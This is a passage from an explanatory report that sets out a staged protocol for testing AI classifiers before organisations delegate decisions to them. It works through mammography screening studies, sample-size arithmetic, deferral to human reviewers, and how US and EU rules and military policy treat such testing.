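The officers may be too pessimistic. They rely on the troubles of driverless cars, but Albergotti, writing a year later, says that such cars now have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. However, pedestrians don't try to fool the cars, so this progress is weaker evidence about war than about other settings without an opponent. No public test has compared Maven with analysts while an opponent tried to fool both.

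The risk of deception also gives armed forces a legitimate reason for secrecy. An enemy who read that Maven's accuracy falls below 30% in certain conditions would know when to move its tanks. But NGA has also left out how many analysts it tested, how experienced they were and whether they saw the same images as the models. Publishing those details would tell an enemy almost nothing about where to hide.

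## A test protocol for deciding whether to delegate

A hospital, benefits office or army that is considering delegation can test the AI system in stages, starting with the cheapest and stopping if the system fails. Benchmark scores can help it choose which systems to test. Reiter, in *AI for Healthcare*, argues that benchmarks can screen out really bad systems but can't identify good ones.

Medical researchers have proposed several such sequences. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) adapted the phases of drug trials in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists six stages, from development on past records to monitoring after deployment. The sequence in the table adds a stage that measures people at work and one in which paid attackers test the system. Its pass marks are examples for an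 invented breast screening service in which 1% of women have cancer.

| Stage | Question | Pass mark | What a pass can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the claim | What has to be true, and what does each error cost? | An outsider could score the test from the document alone | Whether the claim is true |
| Local cases | Does the system work here, at the real base rate? | Less total harm than flagging nobody or everybody | Whether people do better |
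| People on the same cases | Does it match the staff it would replace? | Sensitivity at most 5 points lower, and no more total harm | How staff behave once they see its output |
| Stress tests | Does it fail for some patients, machines or months? | Every group within the margin, with enough cases to tell | Performance in conditions nobody tried |
| Paid attackers | How much does it cost to fool? | An attack costs more than it earns | That no better attack exists |
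| Silent trial | Does it work on live data? | Accuracy and share flagged close to the earlier results | Effects on staff and patients |
| Randomised introduction | Are patients at least as well off? | The whole confidence interval within the margin | Rare harms and later changes |
| Limited delegation | Which cases can it settle alone? | A tolerable upper limit on misses among those cases | Whether it could safely settle more |
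| Random audits | Does it still work? | Fewer errors than the stopping rule allows | Errors that the reference standard also misses |

### Registering the claim and the costs

Before anyone sees a result, the organisation should write down the system's version and threshold, the test cases, the people the system will be compared with, the reference standard and the harm of each kind of error. It should file the document somewhere it can't be changed later, such as a public registry.

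The acceptable loss on each measure depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the screening service decides that missing one cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 women have cancer, losing 5 points of sensitivity means missing 5 more cancers, which is as bad as 250 more false alarms. Losing about 2.5 points of specificity does the same harm. A service that allows a 5-point loss on both measures therefore accepts about twice as much harm from added false alarms as from added missed cancers.

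*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past exams from five British screening services, with a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. The first person to read each exam had a specificity of 95.2%, so the system could have nearly doubled the number of false alarms and still passed. Its specificity was 94.3%, which means about 1,000 more false alarms, and it found about 208 more cancers. A service that would accept 50 additional false alarms for each additional cancer would find this an excellent trade, since the system produced roughly five.

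### Local cases and the people who judge them

To test the system at the real base rate, the organisation should take every case in order of arrival over a set period. Using only cases with complete records can exclude the people who are hardest to reach. Kelly and colleagues left out women without a later screen confirming that they were healthy, and acknowledge that this may have removed some underserved women. A fraud office would also have to investigate a random sample of claims nobody suspected, because otherwise it would learn the truth only about the claims it chose to investigate (the selective labels problem).

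Ten thousand consecutive exams would contain about 100 cancers. If the system finds 85 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. This estimate is precise enough to reject a bad system, but not to show that a good one matches the staff.

The fairest human score may already be in the organisation's records. Kelly and colleagues compared the system with the decisions readers had made at the time, under their usual workload and with real patients depending on them. The main comparison was with the first reader, because second readers at four of the five services could see the first reader's opinion. The system's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first readers' was 43.7%. Both figures look low because the reference standard included cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the exam. The system also had higher sensitivity than the final decision after two readers and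 any arbitration, which is the process a screening service would be replacing.

Old records can understate the AI's accuracy because only the women whom the readers recalled had further tests straight away. A cancer that only the AI flagged counts in its favour only if someone diagnoses it later, so long follow-up helps. If no past decisions exist, the organisation can mix cases with known answers into its staff's ordinary work.

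### How many cases are enough

If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n when n is large. For 3,000 cases, the bound is 0.1%. A single error among the 3,000 raises it to about 0.16%, and the organisation would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 0.1%. The cases have to be independent, so 3,000 frames from one drone video don't count as 3,000 cases.

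An error rate of 0.1% can still be too high. Suppose a service's 10,000 exams include 100 cancers, and the system clears 6,000 of the exams without a radiologist. If 0.1% of the cleared women have cancer, the system misses 6 of the 100 cancers on those exams alone. Limiting that loss to one cancer in 100 requires an upper bound on the error rate of 1 in 6,000, and establishing that bound requires 18,000 cleared exams with no missed cancers.

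Comparing sensitivities takes even more people. Suppose the AI and the staff both have a true sensitivity of 85%, and the service wants to show that the AI isn't worse by 5 points or more. It assigns each woman to one or the other. The number of women with cancer needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 800

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly passing a system that is 5 points worse to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing a system that is truly equal (80% power). At a base rate of 1%, each group needs 80,000 women to include 800 with cancer, for a total of 160,000 women. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple these sample sizes.

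A paired design, in which the AI and the staff judge the same cases, needs far fewer people because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If d is the share of true cases that exactly one of them gets right, and the two sensitivities are equal, then

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / 0.05²

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the limits of d, the share of cancers on which the AI and the staff disagree. Here d is at most 25.5%, when the AI's errors are unrelated to the staff's. Even then, the service needs 800 women with cancer in total instead of 1,600. If d is only 10%, the service needs about 314, which means screening about 31,400 women.

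This formula gives too small a sample when the disagreement rate is about as low as the margin. *Is a Single Nephrographic Phase Computed Tomography Sufficient for Detecting Urothelial Carcinoma* planned a paired comparison of two ways of scanning for cancer, with a margin of 7.5 points and expected disagreement on 5% to 10% of patients. Its more careful method required 200 to 229 patients, while the formula would give 70 to 140.

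Real trials show a similar reduction in sample size. MASAI randomised 105,934 women, while ScreenTrustCAD, which was paired, included 55,581, of whom 269 had cancers found at screening, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. Many researchers don't calculate a sample size at all. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 131 studies of commercial software for eye images, and only 29 of them did.

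### Stress tests and paid attackers

A system can work badly for one group even if its average performance is good, but most groups are too small to test well. Kelly and colleagues had only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity. The system's sensitivity for them was 4.8 points lower than the first readers', and the true gap could have been as large as 16 points, so the result failed the 5-point margin. With so few cancers, nobody knows yet whether the system is worse for these women.

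Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group. Two of the services later ran the system on new patients for about two months, during which screening found cancers in 73 women. At that rate, a group that made up a tenth of the women would take more than three years to provide 150 cancers. Hospitals can test small groups sooner by pooling stored cases.

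Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a service checks 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail even if the system works equally well for all of them. The service should therefore list the groups in advance and retest any that fail on new cases before drawing conclusions.

Equipment is easier to check because many of its effects appear before diagnoses are known. On one manufacturer's older mammography machines, Google's system would have recalled 6.3% of women, compared with 10.9% on a newer model from the same manufacturer. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends that developers also document tests on deliberately difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before doctors see the output. Testing for seasonal changes requires cases from every season.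 An army should include images with snow on the ground, and a benefits office should include cases from the weeks after a rule change.

If anyone would gain from fooling the system, the organisation should hire people to try. They should have the access a real opponent could get, a budget of time and money, and payment for each success. After each repair they should try again, because defences that stop one attack often fail against the next, as those of the Go program KataGo did.

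The pass mark should compare an attack's cost with what it earns, because requiring that no attack succeeds would be unrealistic. Suppose the attackers spend £40,000 finding a way to get false benefit claims worth £2,000 each past the system. A criminal who spent the same would profit from the 21st claim onwards, so the agency needs other checks that would detect the pattern before then. An army should compare the price of a decoy with the value of what the decoy protects.

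### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions don't see its output. The test can expose problems with live data without putting anyone at risk.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at a Toronto children's hospital to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney in the trial.

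The new patients were younger, and a larger share of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, so the researchers first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney. This raised the AUC only to 0.51. Most of the problem came from the file format, because the model had learned from JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team had used the first silent trial to find the fault, so it needed new cases to confirm the repair. In a second silent trial, the AUC was 0.91.

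Google's system had a different problem when Kelly and colleagues ran it silently at 12 London screening sites. It ranked exams as well as before, but they had chosen its threshold using data from 2016, and by 2023 the machines and the women being screened had changed. The researchers wanted the system to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. After about two weeks, they saw that its recall rate was far above that limit and made the threshold stricter.

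| Share of women recalled | System | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The new threshold met the target at one service and missed it by more than 3 points at the other. A service that had used the original threshold on real patients would have sent more than twice as many women for further tests as a human reader would have.

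A silent trial is also the last chance to measure the system before it influences staff, whose orders and diagnoses can then make its predictions look correct. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and far fewer checked the outputs against what was wrong with the patients. No formal guidelines exist for these trials. Melissa McCradden, one of the researchers, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

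### Introducing the system

Staff who see the system's output may rely on it too much, ignore it or have more time for difficult cases, so a good silent trial doesn't guarantee good results in use. The organisation can measure the effect by randomly choosing which cases go through the new process. If staff can't switch between the old and new processes, the organisation can introduce the system at its sites in random order, as US veterans' hospitals did with software for finding polyps.

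Another design randomises only the cases where two methods disagree, since the choice between them matters only then. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* describes a fertility trial in which every woman had two different tests of her fallopian tubes. If the results disagreed, the trial chose at random which one would guide her treatment. A hospital could do the same with an AI and a radiologist. If they disagree on 8% of 50,000 scans, it has to randomise only 4,000 patients. But a radiologist still has to read every scan, so this design can't show what happens once radiologists read fewer of them.

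A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested limited delegation directly. For 31,301 women, radiologists carried out the usual double reading alongside a process in which software cleared low-risk exams on its own and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The new process cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under the usual double reading. But it recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the non-inferiority test for recalls.

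Whether the results justify adopting the software's process depends on the standard a service registered beforehand. For women who had ordinary digital mammograms, the process found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled about 13 more, or eight additional recalls for each additional cancer. That would satisfy a service that had judged a missed cancer to be as harmful as 50 false alarms, but not one that had promised not to recall more women. A service that chooses its standard after seeing the results can justify either decision. For women who had tomosynthesis, a kind of three-dimensional mammogram, both rates stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%. A cautious service could start by delegating only those exams, but it should first confirm the result, because it comes from a secondary analysis.

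The organisation should define the delegated cases by facts it knows before the system decides, such as the type of machine, the patient's age and the system's score. All other cases go to people, including those the system can't process. Google's system, for example, didn't accept exams with breast implants or missing views.

### Letting the system pass cases to people

A system can also abstain, which means declining to answer when it is too uncertain. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. If a wrong answer is as bad as the cost of 50 human reviews, and the reviewer is always right, the system should settle a case itself only when its probability of error is below 1 in 50.

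Real reviewers make mistakes too. Learning to defer therefore takes the person's ability into account, and the system passes on a case when

P(person is right | case) ≥ P(AI's answer is right | case)

Suppose an AI has 90% confidence in its classification of each of two X-rays. If people are right about 93% of images like the first and 80% of images like the second, the AI should refer only the first to a person. This rule treats all errors as equally bad, so an organisation that cares more about missed cases would have to compare expected harms instead.

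*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested a version called CoDoC that works with an existing AI system without changing it. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each level of the AI's score. It then passes cases to clinicians when the score falls in the range where clinicians do better. The table gives results for 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer.

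| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers plus arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, passing cases to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The combination matched the readers on sensitivity and beat them on specificity with a third of the work. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The experiment was a simulation on old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical. Radiologists who saw only the cases that were difficult for the AI might read them differently.

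In a test on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three commercial tuberculosis detectors but didn't help the two strongest. Even when the researchers fitted its deferral rule to the test cases themselves, which gave it an unfair advantage, it hardly improved on those two. Those detectors' confidence scores didn't show which cases a radiologist would have judged better. An organisation can run the same check on its own records before it designs a process around deferral.

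Software that can abstain is already used in routine screening. Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study* describes a study of more than 460,000 women in which software labelled mammograms normal, suspicious or unclassified.

An organisation can have both a person and the AI judge each case, rather than rely on the AI's confidence, and decide in advance what to do when they disagree. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* simulated two such rules for an AI and one emergency doctor reading chest X-rays. Flagging a patient when either one did gave 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Requiring both to flag the patient raised specificity to 99.5% but cut sensitivity to 45%. Among 10,000 patients with a base rate of 1%, the "either" rule would find 45 more cases than the "both" rule and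 raise about 940 more false alarms, or about 21 for each additional case.

### How deferral fails when conditions change

Deferral rules depend on estimates from past data, so distribution shift can make them unreliable, just as it can the classifier. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) lists distribution shift among the conditions in which passing on low-confidence cases can fail. If the AI is still confident when it is wrong, like the Air Force's missile recogniser, it keeps cases it should pass on. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied their AI to a new group of American women, it became less accurate. CoDoC still improved on both the AI and the radiologists, but only after the researchers retuned it on exams from the new population, including 139 with cancer. A hospital that used the original rule without retuning it couldn't count on the same improvement.

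The people can change as well. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) points out that if experts behave differently after the system is trained, it will send them cases the machine would judge better, or keep cases they would judge better. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

To see how much this matters, they simulated a radiologist who tired during each working day and recovered somewhat after midday breaks. A standard deferral rule had an average AUC of 0.79, while a rule that tracked the radiologist's recent performance reached 0.84. The researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller. They also replayed the recorded answers of three people who had labelled photographs. For the person whose accuracy fell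 most, tracking raised the combined accuracy by 3.8 percentage points.

A system that tracks a person's performance can measure it only on the cases it passes on. If it classifies a radiologist as tired and stops sending cases, it can't detect when the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to collect this information.

### Random audits and a stopping rule

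Having people audit a random sample of the cases that the system would settle alone provides information that the deferral rule needs, reveals errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, and keeps staff in practice. The auditors shouldn't know the system's answers, and the sample has to include cases that the system classifies with high confidence.

A stopping rule sets in advance how many errors will end the delegation. Suppose a benefits office lets a system approve routine claims and accepts one wrong approval in 1,000. Every quarter, it investigates 1,000 approved claims chosen at random, and it returns all claims to staff if four or more were wrong. If the true error rate is still 0.1%, the chance of stopping in any quarter is 2%. If the rate has risen to 0.5%, the chance is 74%, and at 1% it is 99%.

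A system that keeps to 0.1% still has about a one-in-three chance of triggering the rule within five years. The office can tolerate this if stopping means a few weeks of human review while someone looks for a cause. A more lenient rule would cause fewer needless stops but leave a worsening system in use for longer.

Audits are slow when the truth takes years to emerge, as it does with missed cancers, so the service also needs faster signals. Kelly and colleagues monitored the recall rate and detected the bad threshold within two weeks. But the recall rate can't reveal missed cancers, and their weekly figures varied so much that a gradual change would have been hard to see. The service should pause delegation after some events without waiting for statistics, such as a new scanner, a software update or a change in file format.

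A service can stop delegating only if people can take the work back. One that dismissed more than half of its radiologists after a 63.6% fall in workload would have too few left to read the returned exams, so it should keep enough staff or arrange cover with another hospital. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice.

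### When models change faster than trials

Developers object that a model will be out of date before a trial of it ends. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined hospital systems that predict when patients will deteriorate. Silent evaluations took 4.4 months on average and small trials took 10.1 months, so a hospital that did both would need more than 14 months. AI companies now release several models in that time.

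An organisation that has tested one version can often keep using it. If a newer version has a higher benchmark score, it may be better, and the organisation can check without repeating the whole protocol. It can run both versions on a stored set of recent local cases and have experts examine the disagreements. If the versions agree on 98% of 10,000 cases, the experts have 200 to examine. The organisation can then run the new version for a few weeks without using its outputs, and repeat the randomised stage only if the update changes what staff see or which cases the system settles.

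This shortcut has two dangers. Developers who repeatedly test against the same stored cases will end up fitting their system to them, so the organisation should keep the cases private and replace them with newly audited ones. Small losses can also add up. If the non-inferiority test lets each update lose up to 5 points of sensitivity, three updates could lose 15. The organisation should therefore compare each update with the original human baseline as well as with the previous version.

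The objection is strongest for systems that a supplier runs remotely and can change or withdraw at any time. If the customer can't freeze the version or learn when it changes, the version it tested may no longer be the one it is using. The customer should then insist on a contract that requires notice of changes, or delegate only decisions where its audits would catch errors before they did serious harm.

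### When waiting also does harm

If a system is better than people, delaying its use to test it harms patients. Google introduced its mammography system in 2020, and years later nobody had used it to diagnose current patients, according to *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* cites a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028.

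The harm done by the delay varies a great deal. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled replacing both human readers in British breast screening with AI. For the 163,016 women invited for the first time in 2024, the net benefit was £26.29 million a year, valuing each additional year of healthy life at £20,000. Of that, £26.01 million was money saved, and the remaining £0.28 million corresponds to about 14 years of healthy life across all those women. If the model is right, a year's delay would cost the health service a lot of money but do patients little harm. The harm to patients could be much greater in a region with no radiologists.

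Any estimate of the harm from waiting must also include the chance that the system is worse. If experts give a system a 70% chance of preventing 20 deaths a year and a 30% chance of causing 60, introducing it everywhere at once would add an average of 4 deaths a year (0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 20). If they put the chance of success at 90%, it would reduce deaths by an average of 12 a year, and waiting would be hard to defend. Even then, installing it at a randomly chosen half of the sites would give half of the expected benefit and provide the comparison needed to detect harm. Few organisations can equip every site at once anyway, so choosing the order at random may cause no delay.

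Patients can also benefit during the test if the system can only add to what people do. In the study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every mammogram as usual. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, a panel of senior readers looked again. The AI could lead to additional recalls but couldn't cancel any, and it helped some women before anyone had to decide whether to delegate.

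### When war permits no trial

Most of the protocol doesn't require combat, although armed forces can't randomly decide which vehicles to bomb or get consecutive cases from an enemy on request. An army can run a system silently on live surveillance while analysts make every decision. During exercises, it can randomly choose which analysts get the software and pay its own soldiers to hide vehicles from the system. Project Maven began in 2017, nine years before the strike on the school in Minab, which was ample time for these tests.

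These tests can't include everything an enemy will do in wartime, and an army can't use strike records to measure sensitivity in combat. But it can investigate its strikes and stop using a system that contributes to too many wrongful ones.

The objection is strongest when people can't act in time, as with a missile seconds from impact. Without the machine there would be no defence, so even a mediocre classifier may save lives. An army can test such a system on a firing range beforehand and restrict it to objects that move like missiles. That argument doesn't extend to a building on a target list, because there is usually time for someone to check a recent photograph.

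## What laws, regulators and standards now require

Neither American nor European law requires the full sequence of tests in the protocol above, from a registered claim to random audits. Regulators mostly ask makers to show how a system performs on its own, and seldom ask how well the staff it might replace do the same job.

### Clearance of medical devices in the United States

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker picks a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and argues that the new one is substantially equivalent to it. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

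The basic comparison is therefore with another device. Suppose a program that marks fractures on X-rays finds 88% of them, and a new program matches it. The new program could be cleared even if radiologists at some hospitals find 93%. Those hospitals would have to find out for themselves that their radiologists do better.

A maker with no suitable predicate can instead use the De Novo route if the device's risk isn't too high. IDx-DR, the autonomous system for diabetic eye disease, used this route in 2018. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, with targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. It reached 87.2% and 90.7%. This is good evidence of how the system performs in real use, because clinic staff took the photographs and the patients were the kind the system was meant for. But the trial compared the system with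 fixed targets, so it didn't show whether eye doctors would have done better on the same patients.

Some software is used without FDA clearance, as Epic's sepsis model was. *AI as health care*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the FDA as relaxing its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review themselves. That makes sense if clinicians have the time and information to do so. Whether they do is worth testing, because wrong suggestions misled radiologists in experiments.

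### Planned updates and monitoring

Makers of AI devices can now get permission for planned updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. They then don't need a new submission for each change, as long as the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The plan lists the changes, describes how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives non-binding advice on writing one.

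For example, a company could plan to retrain its mammography software on images from a new scanner and state beforehand which test the new version has to pass. It couldn't use the plan to turn software that assists radiologists into software that clears exams alone, because that would change the intended use.

This partly answers the complaint that models change faster than anyone can test them. The law also limits the risk that small losses add up over many updates, because a competitor seeking clearance can use as its predicate only the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. But the maker usually tests an update on its own data, so a hospital still has to check the new version on local patients.

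The FDA has been less definite about what should happen after release. In draft guidance from January 2025, it said makers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance, because performance "may change or degrade over time" (HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). Later that year it asked for public comments on how to measure performance in practice, because current test methods don't effectively predict how devices will behave in changing real-world conditions (RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*). Its questions included which measures to use, what should trigger a response, and how people and AI interact.

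Industry groups told the FDA that existing rules were enough for monitoring AI-assisted devices. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* explains that device makers already have to handle complaints, control faulty products and use feedback to improve them. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, called the FDA's interest in monitoring timely but wanted to keep monitoring within the existing quality system.

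Complaints are a poor way to notice a classifier getting worse, though they work well for a device that breaks. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, and a scanner upgrade lowers the software's sensitivity from 85% to 75%. The software now misses 25 cancers instead of 15. The missed cancers are found one at a time over the next two years, and each looks like a miss that good software would also make. Nobody has an obvious reason to complain about the software, although a count of all the misses would show the change.

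Hogan Lovells lists new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance among the FDA's priorities for 2026, but these are still to come. No general rule currently requires every manufacturer to keep measuring accuracy once a device is in use. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 AI devices and found that only three had a linked trial whose main measure was patient outcomes.

### The EU AI Act

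The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. Its maker must test it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand, and must state in the instructions for use how accurate it is and what foreseeable circumstances could lower that accuracy. The system must also resist attempts to fool it with altered inputs or corrupted training data, and withstand errors and faults as far as possible.

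EU legislators have postponed these duties, and the dates depend on the use.

| Use | Treatment under the Act | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Medical software that needs outside certification | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding who is eligible for public benefits | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | Not high-risk | No date |
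| Purely military systems | Outside the Act | No date |

The duties largely do not apply to systems already on the market by those dates unless their makers significantly change the design, but systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply.

The Act doesn't define "appropriate" accuracy by a figure or by comparison with people. Its disclosure duties could still be useful. If the maker of the invented AI declared its 92.5% accuracy on a half-and-half test set without mentioning base rates, it would omit a foreseeable circumstance that makes the system much less useful.

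A welfare model like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably count as high-risk, because it helps an authority decide who receives benefits. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Testing before release wouldn't necessarily have caught Smart Check's problems, since the corrected model did well until the live pilot, so the duties after release are more relevant. Makers must collect data on how their systems perform in use, and the organisations that use the systems must monitor them.

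Banks face no such duties for card fraud. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, and its preamble also states that such systems shouldn't count as high-risk. One defence of this exception is that most wrongly blocked payments do less harm than a wrongly stopped benefit, but a customer whose entire account is frozen may not accept that distinction.

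The military exclusion covers systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a company sells image-recognition software to both an army and a police force, the exclusion doesn't apply to the police use.

### Weapons and military imagery

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current public text (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and suggest them.

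Both kinds of weapon have to pass realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If testers take "adaptive" seriously, they have to let the mock enemy redesign its decoys after seeing the defence. Attackers kept beating the repaired Go programs by adapting in this way. The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests. A new sensor angle, like the one that defeated the Air Force's missile recogniser, would be such a change.

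Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures can require another review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming objects. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

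The directive requires the armed forces to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It sets no maximum error rate, leaving officials to set thresholds, and doesn't require anyone to estimate how often soldiers without the system would attack the wrong target.

The current definition also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover software that helps staff choose targets for separate weapons, as the Maven Smart System does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system itself, which would require a new definition. Under the current one, a weapon could pass every test and still hit a target that was listed by mistake, like the school in Minab.

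An update to the 2023 directive is overdue. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered one within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. On 16 September Oliverio still cited the 2023 directive as the policy. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing but also for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, so the update could tighten or loosen the requirements. The memorandum also ordered officials to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, though these methods may stay secret.

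Gallego (2026), a US senator, questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. His letter, which covers both weapons and software that recommends targets, asks how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily introduced system into causing an incident to make an ally restrict American access to its bases. A test that counted only average errors would miss that danger.

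Human approval doesn't remove the need for such tests. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher who testified to Congress, doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. Testers could measure this by planting wrong recommendations in an exercise and counting how many the supervisors reject. The directive requires the armed forces to demonstrate that operators can exercise appropriate judgement, but it doesn't prescribe that measurement. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone runs such an exercise.

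The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined the Air Force's testing of AI in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023). They found that the Air Force was at an early stage and lacked a standard, repeatable process. Their recommendations, which are not binding, included putting a senior leader in charge of AI testing and preparing for attacks designed to fool AI.

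In 2024 NGA, the imagery agency that works with Maven, announced a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models used on satellite and aerial images. The aim was to judge models from different developers by one standard, which would help a commander choose between them. NGA hasn't published pass marks or results, and an accredited model could be better or worse than the agency's analysts.

### Reporting standards for medical studies

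Medical researchers have their own standards for what a published study should disclose. Three of them cover successive stages of testing.

| Standard | Type of study | What authors should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Tests of diagnostic accuracy | Where the data came from, how the authors divided it between training and testing, how they chose the threshold, and which patients they included |
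| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use in real care | How the system fitted into the work, what training its users had, how often they followed its advice, and any errors or changes during the study |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The software version, which inputs it accepted, what happened to poor or missing inputs, how its output affected decisions, and what errors it made |

These details can change how readers interpret a result. If doctors with an AI do no better than doctors without it, the AI's advice may have been bad, or the doctors may have ignored it. The item on following advice helps readers tell which. The item on poor inputs would help them spot a system that scores well only because it rejects difficult images.

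The standards don't set a minimum accuracy or require a human baseline. A study can follow STARD-AI fully and still report that the system performed badly or that no doctors were tested. Journals can require a completed checklist, but a company that publishes its figures only in a brochure doesn't need one.

### A false accuracy claim

Advertising law applies to accuracy claims in marketing material. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting whether AI had written a text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose text found 53%. Random guessing would have scored about 50% if half of the texts in that test came from AI.

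Workado said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The 98% figure might have been roughly right for academic papers, but most customers wanted to check other kinds of text. Workado made this mismatch worse by telling customers that the training had covered their kind of text.

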